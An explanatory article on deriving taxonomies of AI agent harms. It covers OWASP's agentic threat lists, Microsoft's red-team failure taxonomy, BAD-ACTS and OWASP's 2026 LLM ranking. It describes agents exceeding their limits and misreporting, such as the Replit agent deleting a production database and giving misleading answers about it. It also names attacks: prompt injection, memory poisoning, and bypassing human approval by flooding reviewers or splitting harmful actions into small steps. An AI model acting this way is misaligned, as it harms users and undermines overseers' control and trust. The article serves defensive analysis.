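# Deriving Agent Harm Categories from Expert Enumeration, Incident Data and Security Taxonomies

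## What an agent harm category is and where categories come from

An agent harm category is a named class of unsafe actions by AI agents, or of the damage those actions do, such as "data loss" or "unauthorized purchase". Anyone who counts incidents, compares two products or writes a safety test needs a list of these categories, but there is no standard one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reviewed the frameworks that regulators and independent groups use for AI incidents in general, and found little consistency in how they define, classify or report incidents. Security foundations, university groups and AI companies have written their own lists for agents, which differ because they were based on different evidence. Security engineers tend to list attacks, while researchers who work from news reports can only list what journalists heard about.

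### Agents, traces and incidents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. The OECD similarly describes agents as systems with a degree of autonomy that pursue goals and can perceive and act in physical or virtual environments. How much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent is unsettled. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat being an agent as a matter of degree, based on how much work a system does between points of human involvement. On that view, a chatbot that waits for a reply after every message can count as a low-autonomy agent, while a coding agent that works through the night is a high-autonomy one. A stricter definition excludes the chatbot, so two collections of "agent incidents" can cover quite different systems.

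A trace is the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. A tool call is a request the agent sends to another program, for instance to search a mailbox or delete a file.

"Incident" has several competing definitions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection, also includes near harms. One reason to include them is that people can learn from events that could have caused harm but did not, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes in discussing how to report security incidents that involve agents. But a count that mixes actual and near harms is hard to interpret, so some collections mark realized harm, meaning damage that a real party suffered.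 Under the coding rules of *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a researcher's demonstration does not count as realized harm unless it affected somebody, even if it took place on a live system.

A taxonomy is a set of categories with definitions. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) follows a widely used method in which a taxonomy has several dimensions. Within each dimension, the options must be mutually exclusive (no case fits two) and collectively exhaustive (every case fits one). Lists of agent harms are often less strict, sometimes on purpose.

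### Cause, mechanism, failure, harm

The same event can be classified by its cause, mechanism, failure or harm. The cause is what set the event off, such as an attacker's instruction or a misread request. The mechanism is what the agent technically did, such as misusing a tool. The failure is how people experienced the event, such as having no chance to stop it or not knowing it was happening. The harm is the damage that some party suffered.

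A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. An office worker asks an agent to free disk space on a laptop. The agent deletes the largest item on the disk, a folder that the worker shares with eleven colleagues, and the sync service copies the deletion to everyone's machine. The worker sees a message about 40 gigabytes of free space, but the team has lost two weeks of drafts.

| Level | What it asks | Label in the invented case |
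|---|---|---|
| Cause | What set the event off? | Misread request: the agent took "free space" as permission to delete anything large |
| Mechanism | What did the agent do? | Tool misuse: a delete command on a synced folder |
| Failure | What did people meet? | No chance to stop it: the agent asked for no confirmation |
| Harm | What damage followed? | Lost data, for the worker and eleven colleagues |

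The rows can change independently. Suppose an attacker had left a text file on the laptop with an instruction to delete the folder, and the agent obeyed it (prompt injection). The cause row would be entirely different, but the other three would stay the same. Or suppose the company restored the folder from a backup within minutes. The harm row would be nearly empty, although the agent's behavior was the same.

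Confusing the levels causes practical problems, because people usually notice only failures and harms but fix causes and mechanisms. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, the outside service may have been down, or the service may have returned bad output that the agent didn't check. The user sees much the same thing each time, but the fix belongs in a different place. Of the 771 failures in the largest cluster of the paper's GitHub data, 61% originated outside the agent and 39% in it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of agent traces, describes how a single wrong step can cascade, so people may see the symptom some time after the step that caused it.

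Since the middle of the last century, reliability engineers have recorded cause, failure mode and effect in separate columns of one worksheet. Some agent schemes do the same, such as *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour that has separate dimensions for the source of the risk, the failure mode and the real-world harm. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) classify only harms in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. They list nine types, from physical to environmental harm, and leave out causes so that the list does not depend on any particular technology.

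Other schemes change level partway through. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harm by its source when a well-meaning operator causes it, and by its target when a malicious operator intends it. This is sensible because a defender asks different questions in the two situations, but it makes the two halves impossible to compare. Our deleted folder would count as an agent-side failure if the agent misread the request, and as an attack on the colleagues if the worker had wanted it gone.

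### Five sources of categories

In expert enumeration, specialists list harms from what they know, without first sorting recorded cases. They draw on system designs, professional experience, debate with each other, and threat models, which are structured guesses about who might attack what. The best-known example for agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks. Experts can identify a danger before it has hurt anyone, which is impossible from incident records alone. But Wang and colleagues note that categories from threat models describe what a system might do and do not show which failures recur in use.

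Incident-derived categories start from news articles, court filings, complaints and bug reports about real events. Two public collections supply much of this material, the AIID and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC). The OECD's monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and uses language models to separate incidents and hazards from unrelated stories. The choice of archive strongly affects how common a type of failure appears. Li and colleagues applied the same categories to 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, the site where programmers host code and report bugs. Breakdowns of external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub failures and 2.8% of those in the papers. Li and colleagues do not claim that either percentage measures how often such breakdowns happen in the world, and neither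 does.

Traces show the mechanism much more closely, including which command the agent ran, what came back, and how the agent reacted. They tend to leave out what happened outside the trace, such as what the user believed was going on and whether anyone suffered. In the invented case, the trace would contain a successful delete command and a satisfied closing message, but no mention of the colleagues.

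Researchers can also ask a language model to propose the categories, either from its training or from records they supply. The choice makes a large difference, at least in other fields. *ATLAS* (2026), a study of how to classify software repositories (unrelated to the security catalogue of the same name), compared several methods. Categories written from a model's knowledge alone had the best structure but covered only 43% of real repositories. A method that refined its categories over repeated rounds covered 91%.

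The last source of categories is an existing taxonomy. Computer security researchers have catalogued weaknesses and attack techniques for decades, and the non-profit MITRE maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also called ATLAS. Researchers who borrow these finished categories also adopt the assumptions behind them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes security reporting as presuming a malicious actor who exploits a vulnerability and an operator who is the victim. Safety reporting starts from the harm. The deleted folder example involves no attacker, and failures like it fit awkwardly, if at all, into a taxonomy where every entry is an attack.

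A crosswalk is a table or set of rules that assigns the categories or records of an old scheme to the categories of a new one. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe how the US standards agency NIST connects schemes. They use "crosswalk" more narrowly, for a table that links two concepts without describing the link, and they warn that readers of an unexplained mapping must guess at its meaning. One remedy is to state a set relation for each pair. Category A may be a subset of B, a superset of B or equal to B. The two may also overlap, with each containing something the other lacks, or have nothing in common. "Tool misuse" and "data loss" overlap because some misuse destroys data and some does not, and data can also be lost in other ways.

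Even a careful mapping between two taxonomies can mislead if it links only category names. Li and colleagues mapped their 65 failure types onto the 14 in MAST, an earlier taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. For a sample of 50 failures, the mapping by name implied that 33 had no counterpart in MAST. When the researchers inspected the same 50 failures individually, they found 39 without a counterpart. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

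### How researchers code records

Researchers usually turn a set of records into categories by open coding. They read each case, write a short label for what happened without relying on fixed categories, and then group the labels. For example, they might group "deleted the wrong folder" and "emptied the live database" under "destructive action beyond the request".

Researchers then merge and split the groups over repeated rounds. Li and colleagues wrote down their rules for doing this. They merged labels that named the same mechanism in different words, split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, warning sign or remedy, and kept a category only if it helped with diagnosis or engineering. After each change, they rechecked the records they had already coded. These rules involve judgement, and a team that cared about compensation for victims would split and merge categories differently.

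Many events involve more than one problem. In multi-label coding, coders attach every category the evidence supports, as Abercrombie and colleagues do for harms, so percentages can add up to more than 100. The alternative is to assign one primary label, using a rule to choose it. Li and colleagues assign each failure to the stage of work where the defect entered or, if the evidence doesn't show that, to the stage where it first became visible.

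To find out whether the definitions work, two people code the same records separately and compare. Raw agreement flatters them, because some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders sort the same 100 incidents, each labeling 80 "data loss" and 20 "other", and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2, times 100). Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance level.

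Agreement between coders in Li and colleagues' study started at roughly that level, between 0.3 and 0.4, largely because coders read the borderline cases differently. After the team rewrote its boundary rules, two human coders reached 0.65 to 0.71 on a sample of the GitHub failures, depending on what they were labelling. Agreement also depends on who the coders are. A human and a language model reached 0.81 on the names of the GitHub failures, compared with 0.65 between the two humans on failure type. Li and colleagues treat the human–model figure only as auxiliary evidence. A high kappa doesn't make a category good, because two people can apply a useless distinction with perfect consistency.

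Coding can stop at saturation, the point at which further cases require no new category. Saturation is always relative to the source of the cases. A list of categories that has stopped growing on news reports may start growing again once someone reads traces.

### What a category set should be able to do

*Reference-Free Evaluation of Taxonomies* (2025) lists seven criteria for a good taxonomy, including comprehensiveness and reliability. It describes two of the others, conciseness and mutual exclusiveness, as qualities that people observe only when they use the taxonomy. For agent harms, four tests matter most.

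A category needs clear boundaries, so that different people put the same case in the same place. Kappa measures this agreement, and explicit rules improve it. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures from traces, uses a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Before coders record that an agent misread a tool's output, they check that the agent had received relevant output by the failing step and that a connection fault was not the main problem.

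**Coverage of known cases.** Most recorded events should fit a named category, with few left in the residual category, usually called "other". A category as broad as "unsafe behaviour" meets this criterion trivially because it covers everything. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident taxonomies can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

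A fair way to test whether a list of categories covers new cases is to freeze it and then code records that weren't used to write it. Li and colleagues did this with 69 failures from later research papers, and 68 fitted. The exception, "context collapse", may need its own category. The result is encouraging but limited, because the new records came from the same kind of source as some of the old ones. Categories can also become outdated as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues point out that if a taxonomy had been based on technical methods and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other".

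Someone writing a safety test needs a situation to set up, a set of actions the agent could take, and an outcome to check. "Lost data" supplies only the outcome. "Misread request" and "delete command on a synced folder" supply the situation and the action, but not how much damage counts as failing. If a list's categories are all at one level, the tester therefore has to invent part of the test.

Reading category names doesn't reveal whether the categories overlap in practice. In *From Plausible Hierarchies to Useful Taxonomies*, Chellingi, G and Bagal (2026) had an AI agent build category trees for customer feedback. The trees passed every item-by-item check of names, descriptions and hierarchy. But when the researchers looked at where the actual feedback landed, between a third and three-quarters of the records in each tree fell under more than one top-level branch, compared with about a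 fifth in the trees the companies already used. The comparison somewhat favours the companies' trees, because their builders had checked for similar problems.

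## Categories written by experts: OWASP's agentic lists and Microsoft's red-team taxonomy

Two groups of security specialists, OWASP and Microsoft's AI red team, published lists of agent risks in early 2025. The red team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Both groups have since revised their lists, so we can compare the risks they first expected with those they added after seeing more agents in use.

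### OWASP's fifteen threats

OWASP (2024) announced its Agentic Security Initiative in December 2024, promising a "concrete, fact-based compass" to the threats that agents bring. Earlier that month, the vendor Precize was already working on a Top 10 for agentic AI under OWASP's name, in a repository recorded by the code index Ecosyste.ms. The initiative's first guide followed in February 2025. The current edition, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), credits Precize as a source, along with NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, academic research and other industry work.

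The guide relies on threat modelling, in which practitioners ask what they are building, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did a good enough job. OWASP chose not to follow an established method, arguing that formal methods can deter newcomers and that MAESTRO, the method best adapted to agents, also covers many risks that are not specific to them. Instead, OWASP drew a reference architecture of a typical agent, with its model, tools, memory and data sources, and used it to identify threats. Several of these threats correspond to parts of the system. Memory gives rise to memory poisoning, tools to tool misuse, and the channels between agents to communication poisoning.

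| Threat | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | An attacker plants false data in the agent's memory |
| T2 Tool Misuse | An attacker tricks the agent into abusing tools it is allowed to use |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions |
| T4 Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts the system's computing power, memory or services |
| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | Invented information spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
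| T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's plans or goals |
| T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent takes harmful or forbidden actions to reach its goal |
| T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | Poor logs leave nobody able to trace what the agent did |
| T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker poses as an agent or a user |
| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | An attacker exploits the limits of human reviewers, for instance by flooding them with decisions |
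| T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets malicious code to run in the agent's environment |
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker corrupts the messages between agents |
| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent operates outside normal monitoring |
| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | An attacker exploits trust and delegation between agents |
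| T15 Human Manipulation | An attacker uses the agent to mislead a person who trusts it |

The first version stopped at T15, according to *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Part I* (Torkura, 2025), a set of slides summarizing it. By December 2025 OWASP had added T16, the abuse of the protocols that connect agents, and T17, supply chain compromise, in which a component the agent depends on is malicious or vulnerable. Adding T17 reversed an earlier decision. The guide's table includes it, but a passage before the table still states that OWASP introduced no supply-chain threat because its list for language-model applications covers the subject.

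T7 has a more serious inconsistency. According to the table, the behavior arises "without direct malicious input", for example when an agent misinterprets its goal. A few pages later, the guide says the same threat occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or the AI's tendency to bypass constraints. Someone classifying the incident from the previous section, in which an agent misread a request to free disk space and deleted a folder, would probably choose T7 after reading the table but might well reject it after reading the later definition.

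OWASP acknowledges some overlap between T7 and T5. It also discusses "agent hijacking", where an agent takes in manipulated data and acts on it, under both T2 and T6.

### From threats to a Top 10

OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with categories numbered ASI01 to ASI10. In its press release, OWASP (2025) reports over 100 contributors and more than a year of research and review. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), who led the work, describe in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* an early public draft, thousands of comments, and a review board with members from organizations including NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Amazon, Oracle, Cisco and Microsoft. In his slides, *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) names JPMorgan, Airbus, the pest-control company Rentokil and the UK's financial regulator among the organizations OWASP consulted. At least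 one entry had its own leaders, since a contributor to OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* page writes as co-lead of ASI06.

These accounts describe the reviewing in some detail. They do not explain who proposed each entry, how the proposals became ten, or whether the order reflects votes, a risk score or the editors' judgement. (OWASP later brought incident records into the ranking of its 2026 list for language-model applications.)

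Based on a rough comparison of the definitions, the older threats of privilege compromise and identity spoofing fit under ASI03, while communication poisoning and protocol abuse fit under ASI07. Resource overload, untraceability and overwhelmed human reviewers have no entries of their own. The closest entry to the last of these, ASI09, covers people who trust an agent too much rather than people who have too many approval requests to review. Such losses are hard to avoid in a list of fixed length, because every new entry has to displace or absorb an old one.

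Known incidents helped shape the entries, but their role is easy to overstate. Sotiropoulos and his co-leads write that they designed the entries to respond to real events, and that the ten "are not theoretical risks", but their post names an incident for only six. For ASI03 it mentions leaked credentials without identifying a case, and for ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09 it names no case. The slides credit one of the six, a takeover of the early agent Auto-GPT, to the security firm Positive Security, so it was a demonstration rather than realized harm.

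The dates also suggest that incidents mostly illustrated categories experts had already written. OWASP listed rogue agents as T13 in February 2025, five months before a Replit coding agent deleted a production database, the case that now illustrates ASI10. This partly supports expert enumeration. The experts foresaw agents going rogue, but T13 described malicious or compromised agents in multi-agent systems, and the Replit agent was a single agent that nobody had attacked.

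OWASP also maintains a table of known cases, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, which links each case to OWASP's threat lists. In May 2026 a contributor, ppcvote (2026), pointed out that every existing entry came from developer tools or general-purpose agents, and none from agents that make cryptocurrency transactions, and proposed three cases to fill the gap. So even the incident evidence comes disproportionately from the fields in which security specialists work.

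### The ten categories

The definitions and examples below follow Sotiropoulos's slides. Some examples are real cases, and others are scenarios written to explain the category.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Attackers change what the agent is trying to do, usually through text it reads | A hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant send out a whole thread and its attachments when the user only wanted a summary (a variant of the EchoLeak exploit) |
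| ASI02 Tool Misuse & Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | An attacker's input makes an agent treat valid records as "old items"; it deletes them and sends the affected data outside |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent obtains or passes on more authority than anyone intended | A powerful access token leaks from a coding assistant to a lesser agent, which an attacker uses to delete a private code repository |
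| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tools, prompts, models or other agents that the agent loads while running carry malicious logic | Crafted data in a tool for the code site GitHub leads an agent to perform operations that nobody requested |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | A web page tells Auto-GPT to download and run a script, which then breaks out of its isolated environment |
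| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory or stored documents affects its later work | An attacker plants text in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, and the answers are still wrong weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents exchange messages without properly checking the sender or the content | An attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description and intercepts instructions meant for the real one |
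| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault or malicious event spreads through connected agents | A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Attackers exploit people's trust in an agent to win approval for harmful actions | An assistant reports that it has verified a supplier payment, and a finance worker approves a fraud |
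| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent acts against its purpose, like a disloyal employee | Replit's agent invents a maintenance task, deletes a production database and gives misleading answers about it |

The categories overlap, so one example can fit several. In the ASI09 example, the assistant vouches for the payment because someone has poisoned its memory (ASI06). EchoLeak began with a hidden instruction (ASI01), and the assistant then sent data through ordinary email functions (arguably ASI02) with the victim's permissions (arguably ASI03). The entries also sit at different levels. In the previous section's terms, ASI04 describes a cause, ASI05 a mechanism, and ASI09 a failure that people experience. None of the ten is a harm, such as lost money or lost data.

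Overlap between categories does little harm to a security team. Each label suggests a different defense, and a team that uses three defenses against the same attack is probably better protected. Overlap matters much more to someone counting incidents, because the totals depend on how coders treat a case that fits several categories.

Failures with no attacker fit OWASP's categories poorly. In the slides' short definitions, only ASI08 explicitly includes faults that don't involve an attack. The fuller description of ASI10 adds "behavioural drift", which allows it to include the Replit incident. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives a broader version of ASI02, in which agents may misuse tools because of ambiguous prompts. The deleted folder fits that version, but the slides' version would exclude it because it describes ambiguity as something attackers exploit.

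The contributors' jobs probably explain much of this. Most of the supporters OWASP quotes in its press release work in security, and several of their employers sell protection for agents. HUMAN, a security company, used its quotation to promote its own product. Commercial interest doesn't make the categories wrong. People who defend systems for a living know a lot about how attackers behave, but they have less reason to think about failures like the deleted folder.

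### Microsoft's failure modes

According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), Microsoft published a list of failures in older AI systems in 2019. In 2020 it worked with MITRE and 11 other organizations on the catalogue that became MITRE ATLAS. Its red team's taxonomy for agents followed in April 2025.

For *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues first systematically interviewed outside practitioners who build agents, then worked with research, security and product groups across Microsoft. They identified five capabilities that most agents share at least in part: autonomy, observing an environment, acting on it, memory, and collaboration with other agents. They then reviewed existing systems by trying to make them fail, reading their code and examining their threat models. They also studied published research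 and spoke to people designing future agents. "Expert enumeration" is perhaps too simple a name for this method, since some of the evidence came from tests, but the team did not start from a body of recorded incidents.

Microsoft's taxonomy classifies failures as security or safety failures, and as novel or existing. Security failures compromise the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the system, while safety failures typically harm users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents. Existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

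| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4, including loss of organizational knowledge and unfair allocation between users | 6, including agent impersonation and manipulation of the flow between agents |
| Existing | 7, including hallucinations and misinterpretation of instructions | 10, including memory poisoning and human-in-the-loop bypass |

The safety column makes this list broader than OWASP's. The deleted folder clearly fits under "misinterpretation of instructions", which doesn't require an attacker. The column also includes failures that a security engineer might never propose, such as users forming one-sided emotional relationships with an agent.

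Bryan and colleagues list eight effects separately from the failure modes, among them incorrect decisions, denial of service and harm to users. Reliability engineers similarly put failure modes and effects in separate columns, and Bryan and colleagues describe their approach as a failure mode and effects analysis. The separation is incomplete because knowledge loss appears as both a failure mode and an effect.

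Whether a failure is novel or existing depends on judgement, so the two lists differ on which risks agents introduced. Microsoft counts memory poisoning as existing. OWASP, describing much the same attack, stresses that planting data in an agent's live memory goes beyond the older practice of corrupting a model's training data.

Where the two lists agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lists are not fully independent. Pete Bryan, first author of the Microsoft paper, and Dan Jones, from the same red team, both sat on OWASP's review board. Sotiropoulos and colleagues also note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's threat guide.

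Microsoft revised the taxonomy in June 2026, after a year of attacking agents that were already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the tests confirmed some predictions, falsified others and exposed failures that nobody had anticipated. The seven new failure modes are:

- supply chain compromise, where a tool or plugin carries instructions that alter the agent's behavior
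- goal hijacking, where an attacker redirects the agent's final goal without fully compromising it
- trust escalation between agents, where one agent lies about its identity or permissions
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen, for example through text too small for people to read
- contamination of a session, where something planted early biases later steps
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools
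- disclosure of the agent's internal design, which helps an attacker plan.

Some of these additions reflect rapid changes in the technology. The first version had no dedicated category for agents that operate a screen, which have since moved from research into commercial use. Software for the Model Context Protocol accumulated 99 published vulnerabilities in 2025. Experts can only list threats to systems they can imagine, and the first version needed substantial additions after a year.

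All seven additions concern attacks or information useful to attackers, and none is a safety failure. This may reflect the red-teaming method more than the ways agents fail. Red teams are paid to attack, so a year of their work will produce new attacks but is unlikely to reveal that an agent gradually made an organization's staff worse at their jobs. The announcement doesn't list the predictions that turned out to be false, which would have been at least as informative as the additions about how far to trust the original experts.

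The red team succeeded most consistently at getting past human approval. Its methods included wearing reviewers down with requests and splitting a harmful action into small steps, none of which clearly needed review. Microsoft describes the frequency as "very high" but gives no counts. Counts would only measure how often skilled attackers succeed, rather than how often users are harmed. The result still suggests a weakness in the Top 10, which has no separate entry for overwhelming human reviewers.

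### Lists from academic researchers

Chan and colleagues listed the harms of agents in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), before security companies did and before most of today's agents existed. They associated agency with four properties: pursuing goals, planning over long periods, affecting the world directly, and working without detailed instructions on how to reach a goal. The harms they expected included slow, systemic damage and a collective loss of power to AI systems. Because harms like these have no single date or victim, they would be hard to record in an incident database, and a threat model of one company's agent would probably miss them too.

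*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) uses that paper as one source for the harm taxonomy behind BAD-ACTS, a safety test for groups of agents. The researchers combined surveys, studies of individual threats and real examples with their own inspection of agents' common tools and how people misuse each one. One real example was an experimental system that drafted freedom-of-information requests to complete its task.

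Most of the categories are concrete actions, such as buying something without authorization or removing files without permission. That makes them easier to test than a category like "rogue agents". The researchers gave two language models a description of a setting and one category at a time, and asked for specific harmful actions. They stopped when each model had failed to produce a new action 30 times in a row, then checked and edited the results by hand, which left 238 actions. Because the actions are specific, simple rules can detect them in the agent's tool calls. On 100 sampled traces, the rules agreed with human judgement 98% of the time, compared with 80% for a language model acting as judge.

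The BAD-ACTS categories gain precision but omit Chan and colleagues' slow and collective harms, presumably because no single tool call would show them. The stopping rule shows only that two models produced no more new ideas within categories that people had already chosen, so it is no evidence that the categories themselves are complete.

### Cisco's criticism and OWASP's purpose

The month the Top 10 appeared, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argued in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* that existing schemes, including OWASP's lists for language models and for agents, each cover "only slices" of AI risk. They rate OWASP on seven dimensions and give it a full "yes" only for AI security. They give it "partial" for supply chains, for multi-agent systems and tools, and for coverage of a system's whole life cycle. They give it "no" for harmful content, for media other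 than text, and for integrating everything in one scheme.

Cisco's own framework gets "yes" on all seven dimensions, which is unsurprising because they closely follow the principles on which Cisco designed it. The Top 10's rating for multi-agent systems also seems harsh, since the list has one entry on messages between agents and another on failures that spread through them. Hyrum Anderson, a senior director at Cisco and a member of OWASP's review board, was more positive about the list, calling it "a thoroughly validated foundation" in the press release.

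The criticism of scope is still partly right. Chang and colleagues include 25 categories of harmful content, which the Top 10 does not try to cover. For actions, however, their framework has the same bias as OWASP's. It sorts 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques under 19 objectives, all of them an attacker's. The extra detail would help a security team, but it would not make the deleted folder easier to classify.

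OWASP (2025) describes the ten as "a clear starting point" on the list's web page, and has never presented them as a complete inventory. Keren Katz, one of the list's leaders, told SecurityBrief UK that the aim was "simplifying and collating existing guidance". The earlier threat guide likewise refers readers elsewhere for risks that are not specific to agents. This limited scope is a good answer to Cisco for a company deciding what to check first, because a list with 112 subtechniques is a poor place to start.

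That answer is weaker when researchers use the ten categories for measurement, as some now do to code incident records or check what safety tests cover. OWASP's guide listed untraceable actions as T8, but a tally under ASI01 to ASI10 has no row for them, however often they occur.

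## Practitioners' votes against incident records in OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the risks of software built on large language models (LLMs), such as customer-service chatbots. Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgment of security practitioners. For the August 2026 edition (OWASP, 2026), the project also counted recorded incidents, so we can compare practitioners' concerns with the incidents in public databases.

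### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

The security vendor ReversingLabs describes the method in most detail, drawing on the document and on comments from Steve Wilson, who founded the list. OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, then built classifiers to sort them into categories. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of the incidents. OWASP left out the other 1,075, or 14%, because their records had too little detail. This would affect the ranking if some kinds of incident tend to have vaguer records than others.

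The vote carried three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter. The project leaders argued that the list is a consensus product and that a single noisy year of data could wrongly override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They considered a one-quarter weight enough for incidents to move an entry "by a tier" when votes and incidents differ widely.

A calculation with invented scores out of 100 illustrates how this works. The combined score is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents.

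| Risk | Invented vote score | Invented incident score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 |
| Hidden context exposure | 40 | 30 | 37.5 |

Misinformation trails hidden context exposure by ten points in the vote but ranks above it overall. Prompt injection stays first despite having the fewest incidents. An entry overtakes another only if its lead in incidents is more than three times its deficit in votes, so one that trails by 34 points in the vote can never catch up.

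The result also depends on OWASP having averaged scores rather than ranks. With ranks, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would average 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11) and place below an entry that came second in both. Two security vendors, ReversingLabs and Invicti (in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, 2026), report the weights but not the scale, so their accounts don't show how close prompt injection came to losing first place.

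### Where votes and incidents disagreed

SC Media, in an article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, gives the final order. The 2025 places are from Invicti.

| 2026 | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application exposes confidential data | 2 |
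| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, and does damage with them | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or software component is compromised | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker manipulates data to change how the model behaves | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use exhausts computing resources or the budget | 10 |
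| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output looks credible enough for a person or program to act on it | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract instructions or tool descriptions meant to stay hidden | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index an application searches let attackers plant or extract information | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | The application uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

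Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top by incidents, which Invicti calls the widest gap on the list.

Misinformation's rise from ninth to seventh doesn't measure the effect of the incident data. The 2025 order came from an earlier judgment by practitioners, who may have changed their minds since. OWASP also redefined several entries. Misinformation now covers wrong answers that trigger actions in other software, as well as those that mislead a reader. To isolate the effect of the incidents, we would need the order that the 2026 vote alone would have produced. Votes can move an entry a long way. Unbounded consumption rose four places, the largest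 climb on the list, and *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, from another security vendor, Mend.io, attributes that rise to practitioners' votes.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, supported by both the votes and the incident records. In a press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly". Invicti makes the same point, but elsewhere in its article describes sensitive information disclosure as the only entry with full agreement. Practitioners hear about incidents before they vote, so agreement on either entry is not independent confirmation.

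Voters may still be right when their ranking disagrees with the incident record. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, points out that votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has gone wrong. A practitioner can reasonably rank a rare but devastating attack above a common nuisance, but a raw count gives every incident equal weight. Mend.io goes too far in concluding from the incident record that "the most expensive failures" involve no attacker, because the reported results cover the number of incidents, not their cost.

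### Does a "defense effect" explain the low count?

OWASP attributes the shortage of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect". In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, it writes, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the public count understates the risk.

This is plausible, but the low count is not evidence for it. The count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the danger, and a high count would have confirmed their vote. Security teams also work hard to prevent data leaks, yet votes and incidents closely match for sensitive information disclosure. The defense effect can therefore explain the low count only if defenses work better against injection than against leaks.

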